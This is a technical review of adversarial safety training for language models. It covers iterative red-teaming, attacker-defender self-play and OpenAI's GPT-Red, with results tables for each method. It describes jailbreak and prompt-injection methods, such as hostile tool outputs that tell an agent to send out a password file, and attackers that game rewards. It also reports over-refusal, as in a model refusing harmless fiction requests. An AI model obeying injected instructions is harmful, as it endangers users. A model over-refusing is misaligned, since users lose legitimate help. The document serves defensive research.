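| Training | StrongReject | HarmBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
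| Before repair | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| Both models repaired with general safety data | 6% | 12% | 9% |
| Defender alone repaired with ARES data | 6% | 14% | 9% |
| Both models repaired with ARES data | 3% | 5% | 10% |

Liang and colleagues didn't test repairing the defender before the reward model, but their defender-only run approximates this, because repairing the reward model afterwards wouldn't change the defender until another round of training. The defender-only run used 3,000 attack prompts and the full run used 4,000 examples, but the amount of data doesn't explain the gap in results, since the full method already had an unsafe rate of 9% on HarmBench with only 2,000 examples. The defender still improved a great deal in the defender-only run, so the original reward model must have scored many of the attacks correctly.

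Safe RLHF lacks roughly this comparison with general safety data. Both runs started from the same model and repaired both components. One used about 10,800 existing preference pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, while the other used 4,000 examples from attacks on the current system and did better. This is good evidence for red-teaming the current model, although the two datasets also differ in style and in how their answers were produced.

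Repairing the reward model raised its accuracy on safety comparisons from 93.2% to 97.6%. The largest gain was on a difficult set of dangerous instructions, where accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. The repaired model became slightly worse at preferring an answer over a refusal when the request was harmless. The training mix included FalseReject, a dataset meant to reduce over-refusal. Without it, the defender refused 19% of the harmless XSTest requests instead of 10%.

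When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system again, they found failures at a rate of 4.3%, down from 63.5%. They describe many of the remaining failures as ambiguous and argue that removing them would make the system refuse too many harmless requests. The result is encouraging, but the second round used the same framework for building attacks as the first. Liang and colleagues also say that ARES covers only single-turn text and isn't designed to resist optimised suffixes such as those from GCG.

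### Choosing a new recipe each round

MART and ARES have a fixed training procedure. In October 2026, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, described a system that chooses the procedure again in every round. It starts from harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreak data, and runs three attack methods on the current model:

- DARWIN, which discovers, mutates and combines attack strategies
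- JailbreakSkill, which refines a library of reusable attack skills
- MAGIC, which supplies an attacker trained alongside a defender

ReSI then runs short trials that pair each attack source with each of three ways to train the defender. In the first, the model learns to critique its own answers and judge whether they are safe. The second is supervised training on harmful requests paired with harmless ones of similar form. The third is reinforcement learning that rewards safe answers to harmful prompts, and full, safe answers to harmless ones. Each trial normally starts with 512 successful attacks. The two best combinations go on to full training, where GPT-4o, acting as a research agent, helps revise the data mix and settings.

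A candidate replaces the current model only if it passes three checks. It must have a lower attack success rate than the current model on held-out requests. Its rate of answering harmless requests and its score for following instructions may each be at most three percentage points below the original model's. Because the last two checks always use the original model as the baseline, small losses can't accumulate past this limit over several rounds. Among the candidates that pass, ReSI keeps the one with the largest safety gain.

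ReSI is close to constrained alignment in reverse, since it optimizes for safety while limiting the loss of helpfulness. However, it has no multiplier and rejects candidates that fail the checks.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on four current open models. H-CoT attacks a model's written reasoning, and X-Teaming adapts its approach over several turns of conversation. The first four result columns give attack success rates before and after hardening.

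| Model (rounds accepted) | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (2) | 11.1% → 0.5% | 3.8% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B (2) | 85.2% → 2.6% | 53.5% → 3.0% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (3) | 35.2% → 0.7% | 33.3% → 2.0% | 100% → 0% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
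| Safin-1 (1) | 2.1% → 0.4% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 82% → 6% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The X-Teaming results are the most informative because ReSI did not use that attack for training or for choosing between candidates. All four hardened models did better against it than the four frontier models in the comparison, the best of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with an attack success rate of 56.7%. Attackers with a limited budget still broke between a sixth and almost half of the targets.

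H-CoT is a weaker test of generalisation because ReSI used 50 H-CoT requests, which overlap with the final test, to choose between candidates. It did this once a model's success rate on WildJailbreak was below 5%. The checks on harmless requests and instruction-following also share prompts with the final evaluation. Zheng and colleagues say that these results are not independent evidence. The checks are also noisy. With 50 harmless prompts, the measured rate for a model that really answers 96% of such requests has a standard error of almost three points, about as large as the permitted loss.

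ReSI's judge is much more lenient than the one in ARES. GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 (complete compliance) counts as a successful attack. ReSI counts a 4 as a successful defence, even though the answer contains explicitly prohibited content. In ARES, any score above the minimum counts as unsafe, so the percentages in the two tables are not directly comparable.

The recipes changed a lot between rounds. For DeepSeek, the first round used plain WildJailbreak prompts, the second used attacks from JailbreakSkill, and the third combined JailbreakSkill with DARWIN. Each round had 8,400 training examples, but the number of harmless prompts among the safety examples rose from 1,273 in the first two rounds to 4,339 in the third. A fifth of the third round's data came from earlier safety training.

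More training on a promising recipe did not always help. In one Qwen round, a short trial with JailbreakSkill attacks reduced the success rate of H-CoT attacks to 16%. The full-scale version used four times as many examples, but H-CoT success was 26% and the model followed instructions too poorly to pass. The data mix also changed between the two runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Reinforcement learning starting from the failed model reduced H-CoT success to 4% after 20 steps, but it rose to 8% after 50.

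ReSI clearly improved these models, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from choosing a new recipe each round. A direct test would reuse the first round's recipe in later rounds, with fresh attacks and the same compute budget, and compare the results with ReSI's. Zheng and colleagues instead compare ReSI with two other complete methods, which differ from it in several ways.

### Adversarial training without step-by-step scores

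In *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training*, Pengfei Du (2025) aims to reduce the resources the red-teaming loop needs. (He is not the Du who worked on primal-dual DPO.) A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. This can give more precise feedback, but it needs step-level labels and many extra model runs.

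His method does not use these scores. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and mutates prompts, choosing those with the highest weighted sum of attack success, similarity to the original prompt, diversity, transfer to other models and severity. The defender then trains on the attacks from easiest to hardest. The training loss combines ordinary language modelling with terms for robustness, alignment, usefulness and regularisation. To reduce forgetting, the method replays old examples and uses elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

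Du reports using 61% less computation than a basic PRM method (480 GPU-hours instead of 1,240). Robustness scores were 12% to 18% higher on three models. Removing the adaptive regularisation lowered the robustness score from 82.5 to 76.4, which suggests that protection against forgetting helps.

These results are difficult to interpret. The headline attack success rate of 68.2% measures how well the red-teaming system finds attacks, so it is not the hardened model's failure rate. The paper identifies its five models only by size and general type, such as "7B GPT-style", and none of the benchmarks it names measures over-refusal. The paper therefore supports hardening in rounds much less strongly than ARES or ReSI does.

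### How hardening in rounds fails

**Forgetting earlier attacks.** If a round trains only on new attacks, nothing in its loss preserves the defences the model learned earlier. Safe RLHF reduced this risk by keeping solved prompts in the training mix, and by the third round they were the largest group. ReSI can also replay old examples. In its second round on Ministral, 484 of the 1,088 training prompts were replays.

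The best check for forgetting would be to save the attacks from every round and run them against each new model. HarmBench is a partial substitute in ReSI, and attack success rates on it fell or stayed the same for all four models. However, when ReSI's acceptance rule uses H-CoT to measure progress, it lets the success rate on WildJailbreak rise by up to two points over the current model's. Since the current model changes every round, those increases could add up, although the final results show no sign that they did.

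A defender can become very good at refusing one attacker's prompts without becoming much harder to break in other ways. R2D2, for example, resisted GCG but not persuasive rewrites. Zheng and colleagues trained Ministral with A3, which builds pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and the attack success rate fell from 53.5% to 6.5% on HarmBench but only from 100% to 95.6% under X-Teaming. MART is also vulnerable because its attacker learns to preserve the style of the prompts it imitates. Using several attack sources helps if they really differ.

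As the defender improves, each new failure takes longer to find. At the initial discovery rate of 63.5%, ARES needed about 6,300 attempts to collect 4,000 failures. At 4.3%, it would need about 93,000, far more than its limit of 15,000. A developer might then stop because the model seems safe, when the attacker has only run out of new attacks to try.

The scorer also gets less to learn from. In Safe RLHF, the share of labelled pairs in which both answers were unsafe fell from 44% in the first round to 6% in the third. The share with one safe and one unsafe answer, which are especially useful for learning the difference, fell from 15% to 11%. The cost model also classified safety less accurately in the later rounds. Harder prompts may be the main reason, but having fewer clear examples of harm probably contributed.

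The multiplier λ from one round can be wrong for the next round's prompts, especially if the developer also makes the newly trained model the reference. In the worked example, the first round ends with λ at 1.55 and a 25% chance of a full answer to the undisguised request. With that model as the new reference, keeping the chance at 25% requires a λ of only 1.00, while the jailbreak requires 2.47.

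If the developer keeps λ at 1.55, the second round is too strict on the old request, where the chance of a full answer drops to 10%, and too lenient on the new attack, where it is still 68%. Separate limits for each round's attacks would avoid this, but the developer would have to recompute every multiplier whenever the reference model or the prompts change.

Safe RLHF avoided part of this problem by resetting λ at the start of each round and adjusting it during training. MART, ARES and ReSI have no such multiplier. The danger of keeping an old λ is therefore predicted from the formula for the ideal model, and nobody seems to have measured it in a system that combines automated attacks with an explicit cost limit.

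## Training attacker and defender together

In joint training, the defender learns from attacks on a version of itself only a few updates old, whereas hardening in rounds uses attacks on the previous round's defender. At each step, the attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and a judge scores the exchange. Reinforcement learning then makes each side more likely to repeat whatever earned it a good score, so the attacker has to keep finding new attacks as the defender learns to resist the old ones.

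Self-RedTeam (June 2025) and AdvGame (December 2025) applied this idea to small open models, and OpenAI's GPT-Red (July 2026) applied it to much larger models. The main design choices are whether attacker and defender share weights, and whether one side's gain must be the other's loss.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. Each step starts from a seed prompt, which is either a harmful request (such as for a program that deletes government files) or a harmless one of similar form (such as for a program that reads public files). As the attacker, the model tries to rewrite a harmful seed so that its aim is harder to detect but unchanged, or a harmless seed so that it looks suspicious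 but is still harmless. The model then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. In both roles, it reasons privately before writing, and the other role sees only the final text.

WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, acts as the judge. It decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's reward is

R_D = ± r_harm ± r_refusal

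The first sign is positive if the answer is harmless. The second is positive if the defender refused a harmful prompt or answered a harmless one. The attacker receives −R_D, so the core of the game is zero-sum. Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the seed's intent.

The algorithm standardises rewards separately for each role because the same weights learn from opposite rewards. It also subtracts a KL penalty with β = 0.01.

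### What an equilibrium would guarantee

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* proves that if the zero-sum game reaches this equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely, as the judge defines safety. The proof assumes that a harmful answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and a plain refusal counts as safe.

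At equilibrium, the defender never gives a harmful answer. If it did so for some prompt, an attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 or more by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium.

The argument assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models sample their answers. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the guarantee then holds only on average. For example, the defender might give a harmful answer (−1) 30% of the time, and an excellent safe one (+1) otherwise, to a prompt that the equilibrium attacker never sends. Its average score on that prompt would be +0.4, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it if other prompts already hold the defender to +0.3. A limit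 on average cost is weaker for the same reason, because safe answers can offset harmful ones.

Wen and colleagues designed their system, MAGIC, around a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Here the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback always exists, such a defender never gives an answer with a negative reward. This guarantee is stronger, but it follows mostly from the definition, which assumes good responses to prompts outside the attacker's repertoire. Training covers only the prompts the attacker writes.

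Both theorems also omit the KL penalty, but this matters little in practice. By the odds formula, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds against a harmful answer by e^100. When a trained defender still fails, the cause is much more likely to be limited training, poor generalisation to new prompts or a mistaken judge than the KL penalty.

More importantly, neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, so evidence that joint training works has to come from attacking the trained models.

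### How much self-play improved safety

The Self-RedTeam experiments used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which had already gone through safety training. Each run took about two to four hours on four GPUs. Three attacks that played no part in training gave these success rates on the Qwen models:

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
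| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Every rate fell, but X-Teaming still broke most of the targets. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so one would expect it to help least against a multi-turn attack like X-Teaming. The paper's reported improvement of "up to 95%" comes from plain harmful requests, on which Llama's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, it fell from 25.9% to 14.4%.

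A comparison on Qwen2.5 14B helps to isolate the effect of using an attacker that changes during training. Training the defender on a fixed set of prompts lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts from 74.2% to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%. The gap was smaller on HarmBench's adversarial prompts (8.4% with fixed prompts and 6.4% with self-play), and the two methods did equally well on DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks from the internet. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer in a comparison without the extra supervised training described below. The improvement seems worth the extra time, though the largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds.

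Training against a changing defender also made the attacker's tactics more varied. When researchers trained the attacker against a fixed defender, it used the same tactic in 86.3% of its prompts and kept the seed's intent only about 60% of the time. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of its prompts.

Helpfulness was harder to preserve. Self-play alone cut the 14B model's AlpacaEval win rate from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding supervised training on the original model's own answers restored it to 38.1%, but raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%. Much of the drop in win rate seems to come from the private reasoning, since a version without it scored 37.7% on AlpacaEval with no supervised training. On Llama, however, the version without reasoning answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 93.6% for the full method.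 The full method still lowered Llama's AlpacaEval score from 24.7% to 21.4%.

### Separate models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both shared weights and zero-sum rewards. They argue that the two roles need separate weights because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is not a safe assistant. They also argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's job too easy. If a strange prompt causes the defender to produce gibberish, the defender has failed, and the attacker receives the full reward for an attack that achieved nothing.

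How strong this objection is depends on the judge. Under Self-RedTeam's labels, gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt is harmless, so the attacker loses the r_harm part. It wins the r_refusal part if WildGuard does not count gibberish as a refusal. The incentive to elicit gibberish is weaker than under a judge that grades the quality of each answer, but it doesn't disappear.

Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame method gives the attacker its own objective. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one, and the defender is rewarded for the reverse. Gibberish is neither compliance nor a good deflection, so it no longer earns a reward. A deflection offers safe information on a related subject, which makes it a better target for the defender than a bare refusal.

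The judge compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time. For each seed:

1. The attacker writes two prompts.
2. The defender writes two answers to each prompt.
3. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, and the defender learns from both choices through a DPO loss.
4. The judge compares the two winning answers from the attacker's point of view, and the attacker learns which of its prompts worked better.

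A prompt that changes the meaning of its seed automatically loses to one that doesn't. Copies of the attacker and defender with moving-average weights generate the prompts and answers, which keeps the data from changing abruptly after each update.

Paulus and colleagues also claim that this game has a unique equilibrium. The KL penalties make each side's problem strongly concave, at least for idealised models that can set the probability of every answer independently. But the claim has a gap, because the defender's best answer in their derivation depends on the seed and its label, while the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If a harmful and a harmless seed could lead to the same prompt, the defender's best answer would depend on how often the attacker writes that prompt from each seed, so the defender's problem would no longer be independent of the attacker.

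The experimental results are better than the theory. Paulus and colleagues used HarmBench requests to attack Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B directly after training. They used the released Self-RedTeam version of Qwen and trained the Llama version themselves from public code.

| Attack | Qwen as released | Qwen with Self-RedTeam | Qwen with AdvGame | Llama as released | Llama with Self-RedTeam | Llama with AdvGame |
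|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks and about equally well against GCG's unreadable ones. This fits its training, in which a KL penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary language. A quarter of the GCG attacks still succeeded, so an equilibrium among readable prompts would give little assurance that the defender can resist unreadable ones.

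Knowledge and instruction-following stayed close to their original levels. MMLU did not change on Qwen and fell by 0.2 points on Llama, while scores on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests, rose on both. Over-refusal is a more serious problem. Compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 100% to 94.4% on Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% on Llama. Paulus and colleagues call this loss slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. Llama's compliance on XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so the refusals seem to be concentrated on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

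### Which parts of AdvGame matter

Results on variants of the Qwen model suggest that training the attacker contributes less than one might expect. These results are success rates on fixed sets of adversarial prompts.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
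| No moving averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO with numerical rewards | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Training against an attacker that never learns to jailbreak makes the defender only 0.4 points worse on HarmBench, but it roughly doubles the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. Removing the pairwise judge or the moving averages weakens the defender far more. A learning attacker clearly helps, but the quality of the feedback and the stability of training seem to matter more. Because these benchmarks use fixed prompts, they may understate the benefit of a learning attacker, which should be largest against attacks that adapt.

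The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate weights and non-zero-sum rewards. It did slightly better on HarmBench (14.9% compared with 16.8%) and much better on WildJailbreak (22.3% compared with 41.1%). The two methods also used different judges, so these results are weak evidence that the non-zero-sum rewards in particular helped.

### Keeping the attacker capable and honest

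Llama 3.1 8B often refuses to rewrite harmful requests, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with refusals removed as the attacker. For MAGIC, Wen and colleagues instead used supervised learning to train the attacker on 20 rewriting strategies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning for the harmful examples.

MAGIC then alternates between the two models, freezing one while GRPO updates the other. Facing a fixed opponent for a while should make each side's learning steadier, though it adds a short delay. The reward is zero-sum apart from a format term for the attacker. On Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, Wen and colleagues report better defence than their baselines, including Self-RedTeam, without a loss of helpfulness. They also found that making the defender follow a reasoning format harmed its general abilities, which is consistent with the AlpacaEval losses in Self-RedTeam.

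An attacker can also cheat by abandoning the harmful request. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, prevent this by multiplying two scores:

R = (1 − refused) · (specificity + convincingness) / 2 · intent

Here "refused" is 1 if the defender refused and 0 otherwise, and "intent" measures how fully the answer meets the original request. The attacker starts with no jailbreak templates or examples and has to discover its own tactics.

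The defender in CHASE, Llama 3.1 8B, complied with the new attacks so consistently that GRPO had little to learn from. Han avoided this problem by filtering prompts. After GRPO, the defender refused 48% of the attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many answers per attack, kept the best refusals, filled the gaps with refusals from another model, and trained the defender on the resulting set with supervised learning.

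StrongREJECT scores how useful a harmful answer is, from 0 to 1. One cycle lowered the average score across five unseen attacks from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. On JailbreakBench, AutoDAN's score fell from 0.509 to 0.128, but PAIR's fell only from 0.705 to 0.565, and translation into rare languages became more effective (0.040 to 0.115). Replacing the attacker's prompts with PAIR prompts in the same pipeline gave an average reduction of only 28.6%, so the learned attacks were better training data. Because these figures come from a single cycle, they are not evidence about co-evolution. Two more cycles increased the reduction to 76.0%.

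The training made the model much less helpful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in reasoning. The model refused none of 100 ordinary requests but answered only 44.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, and only 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games and fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues present this as a sensible heuristic because so many jailbreaks use fiction, but it would make the model a poor assistant for a novelist.

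The last difficulty is forgetting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use one model in both roles, as Self-RedTeam does, and add a memory of failures. When the defender does badly on an attack, the algorithm stores the prompt, and when the attacker does badly on a harmful goal, it stores the goal. It later picks items for replay by the score

(1 − reward) + c · √( ln N / (n + 1) )

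where n is the number of times the item has already appeared, N is the size of the pool, and c sets the weight on rarely used items. With N = 100 and c = 0.5, an attack with a reward of 0.2 that has come up once scores 1.56, and one with a reward of 0.5 that has never come up scores 1.57. The algorithm therefore returns to the worst failures without ignoring the rest. It drops an item once the model handles it well.

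On Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 2.4% for PAIR and from 85.2% to 1.7% for GCG. On Vicuna 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 85.3% to 6.7%. These are the largest reductions of any method here, but the test was unusually harsh. PAIR succeeded against unhardened Qwen2.5 7B 80.4% of the time in these experiments, compared with 45.0% in Paulus and colleagues' experiments and 30.5% in the Self-RedTeam tests, so neither the reductions nor the hardened models' success rates are comparable across these studies.

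Wang and colleagues' objective also shows why shared weights need care. It adds the attacker's reward, weighted by a factor λ, to the defender's. The two rewards always sum to 1, so when λ = 1 the total is constant and no change to the model can improve it. Training can make progress only if each reward applies just to the text the model wrote in that role.

### GPT-Red and a population of defenders

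OpenAI tried joint training on a much larger scale with GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker started from GPT-5.5. All the results come from OpenAI itself.

GPT-Red focuses on prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The user asks for something ordinary, and a third party puts hostile instructions in a web page, email or file. GPT-Red also trains on direct injections, where a message with low authority is meant to override the developer's instructions, and to a lesser extent on jailbreaks.

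Each step of training works as follows:

1. The program selects a task, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses an insertion point, usually the result of one tool call, and gives the attacker a goal such as sending a password file to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender through a tool, and submits one.
4. Automatic checks and language-model judges decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
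5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both.

Without validity checks, an attacker with full control of a tool's output could succeed with attacks that no outsider could carry out. GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool response or a few unprotected files. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to translate it.

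The rewards are usually asymmetric. If the defender ignores the planted instructions but also fails to finish the user's task, neither side succeeds. A zero-sum reward would have to count that outcome as a win for one of them.

The attacker becomes more efficient as it practices on the defender. Given the same number of queries, an attacker that repeatedly refined one attack succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. Some attacks found in training were also new to OpenAI, including text that imitates the defender's private reasoning.

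In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tactics, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed when replayed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe each defender. In smaller controlled runs, defenders trained against a learning attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could query the defender.

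### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI generated attacks with GPT-Red and added them to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, as it had done with weaker versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6, the model that people use, learned from the output of joint training but was not GPT-Red's opponent in self-play. Its training was therefore closer to hardening in rounds than to joint training.

Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole datasets and the entire area of coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best one. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, fewer than 4% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from that contest, after a manual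 check overturned one apparent success. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

These are large improvements, and the held-out coding tasks are a fairly demanding test. The comparison with GPT-5.1 doesn't isolate GPT-Red's effect, because the two models differ in many other ways. The same attacker also supplied the training data and measured progress. The defender's task reward discourages needless refusals, and Wallace and colleagues say they track over-refusal alongside robustness. But robustness scores alone don't show how well GPT-5.6 handles harmless requests.

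The results also provide little evidence about jailbreaks, which Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has trained on less. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, one jailbreak method, X-Teaming, still broke GPT-5.6-Luna more than half the time.

### How each system discourages blanket refusal

A reward for safety alone would favour a defender that refuses everything, and the six systems deal with this in different ways.

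| System | What a needless refusal costs the defender | Other protection for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | It loses r_refusal | Harmless seeds, KL penalty, supervised training on the original model's answers |
| AdvGame | It loses to a more compliant answer | Harmless seeds, KL penalty |
| MAGIC | It loses a refusal reward | Equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, KL penalty |
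| CHASE | Nothing during reinforcement learning | Harmless examples in the supervised stage, frozen base weights |
| Self-play with replay | Nothing in the stated reward | None in the stated objective |
| GPT-Red | It loses the reward for completing the task | Ordinary capability tasks in GPT-5.6's training |

Harmless prompts are useful only if the defender can't easily tell them apart from attacks. CHASE answered every ordinary request but refused most of the borderline ones, probably because its harmless examples looked nothing like jailbreaks. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame avoid this by having the attacker disguise harmless requests too. GPT-Red's task reward is attractive because an injection arrives during legitimate work, so the defender always has something useful to do besides refuse, whereas a plainly harmful request includes no such task.

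Even a reward for answering harmless prompts fixes a trade-off that nobody chose explicitly. Suppose that Self-RedTeam's defender sees a prompt with a probability q of being harmful, and must either refuse or answer in full. Compared with answering, a refusal gains 2·r_harm + 2·r_refusal if the prompt is harmful and loses 2·r_refusal if it isn't. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward when

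q > r_refusal / ( r_harm + 2 · r_refusal )

With equal rewards, the defender should refuse any prompt that has more than a one-in-three chance of being harmful. That chance also depends on the training mix, in which half the seeds are harmful. If only 1% of prompts in use were harmful, a prompt with the same evidence of harm would have about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. Most everyday requests look innocent enough to stay below the refusal threshold, but a harmless prompt that resembles a jailbreak could easily exceed it.

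### Adding an explicit limit

None of these six systems sets a limit on harm and adjusts a multiplier to enforce it. The symbol λ in Wang and colleagues' objective is the fixed weight on the attacker's reward, and their τ is the threshold for dropping items from the replay pool.

In Self-RedTeam, for example, a developer could multiply r_harm by an adjustable weight λ and raise λ while harmful answers to attacked prompts exceed the limit. If the two base rewards are equal, the refusal threshold becomes 1/(λ + 2), so it falls from 33% at λ = 1 to 17% at λ = 4. Unlike a fixed weight, λ rises if the attacker discovers a better tactic.

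A second limit on refusals of harmless prompts, like Han's 10% cap, would be just as useful. AdvGame's Llama model would have exceeded that cap long before its compliance fell to 69.9%, and a rising multiplier would have pushed it back towards answering harmless prompts. If both multipliers kept rising, the developer would learn that the model couldn't meet both limits against that attacker. This setup would be a practical version of the worst-case constrained problem, with a trained attacker in place of the exact maximum.

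The average cost should include only valid attacks. GPT-Red gives an invalid attack a reward of zero, which is sensible for training the attacker, but counting that attack as a safe outcome would make the measured cost too low. If 40% of attacks lost their harmful intent and the defender failed on 10% of the rest, the measured failure rate would be 6% instead of 10%.

Stability is the larger concern, because the multiplier would be a third quantity that reacts to the other two. The simplest example is the game L = u · v, in which one side changes u to lower L and the other changes v to raise it. The equilibrium is u = v = 0, but if both sides take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step. After 200 steps, the length of a Self-RedTeam run, they are 2.7 times as far away as when they started. The term λ · (cost − τ) has the same form. A KL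 penalty counteracts this tendency but may be too weak when β is small.

In a language model, the cycle might begin when the attacker finds a new tactic. The measured cost jumps, λ rises, and the defender starts refusing more. Once the defender learns to resist the tactic, the cost drops below the limit and λ falls again. The defender then becomes more permissive, perhaps towards older tactics that the attacker has stopped using, and the attacker rediscovers them. Wallace and colleagues did not use a multiplier but still observed the first half of this pattern, with the attacker's success rate dipping each time the defender learned to resist a tactic.

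Several techniques from these systems could help. Moving averages made a large difference in AdvGame, even though it has no multiplier to destabilise training. MAGIC's alternating schedule would let the attacker adapt to a fixed defender before the developer measures the cost and updates λ. It would also be safer to leave λ out of the attacker's reward, so that changing the penalty for harm doesn't change what the attacker is rewarded for.

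λ can fall merely because the attacker has forgotten old attacks, and storing those attacks could prevent this. Wang and colleagues' replay pool is not suitable for this purpose, because it keeps attacks that still work and discards those the defender has learned to handle. The average cost on that pool would stay high however safe the model became, so λ would keep rising. A developer would need a separate archive that keeps every valid attack, whether or not it still works.

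## Testing whether the hardening holds

A hardened model may refuse more attacks because it has learned to detect the harmful request in them, or because it has learned what its training attacks look like. Both lower the attack success rate on the training attacks, so telling them apart requires testing the model on attacks from a different source.

### Attack families held out of training

The test should use whole families of attack that played no part in training or in choosing between candidate models. Held-out prompts from the training attacker aren't enough, because they share the patterns of the prompts used in training. *MixAT* gives an example in which Qwen2.5 14B was trained on PAP's persuasive rewrites and then tested against other attacks on 40 HarmBench requests.

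| Attack | Success before | Success after training on PAP rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| PAP | 57.5% | 10.0% |
| TAP | 75.0% | 27.5% |
| PAIR | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| AutoDAN | 37.5% | 0% |
| GCG | 70.0% | 67.5% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 100% | 2.5% |
| At least one of these, or a direct request | 100% | 85.0% |

The model clearly learned a defense more general than resistance to PAP, since hand-written jailbreaks almost stopped working. But GCG worked about as well as before, and an attacker free to choose the method could still break 85% of the requests. With only one held-out family, the conclusion would have depended on which family was chosen, so developers need to test on several dissimilar ones.

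Held-out attacks can be simple rewordings that take almost no effort to test. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They blame training sets that cover too little of the range of prompts people are likely to write.

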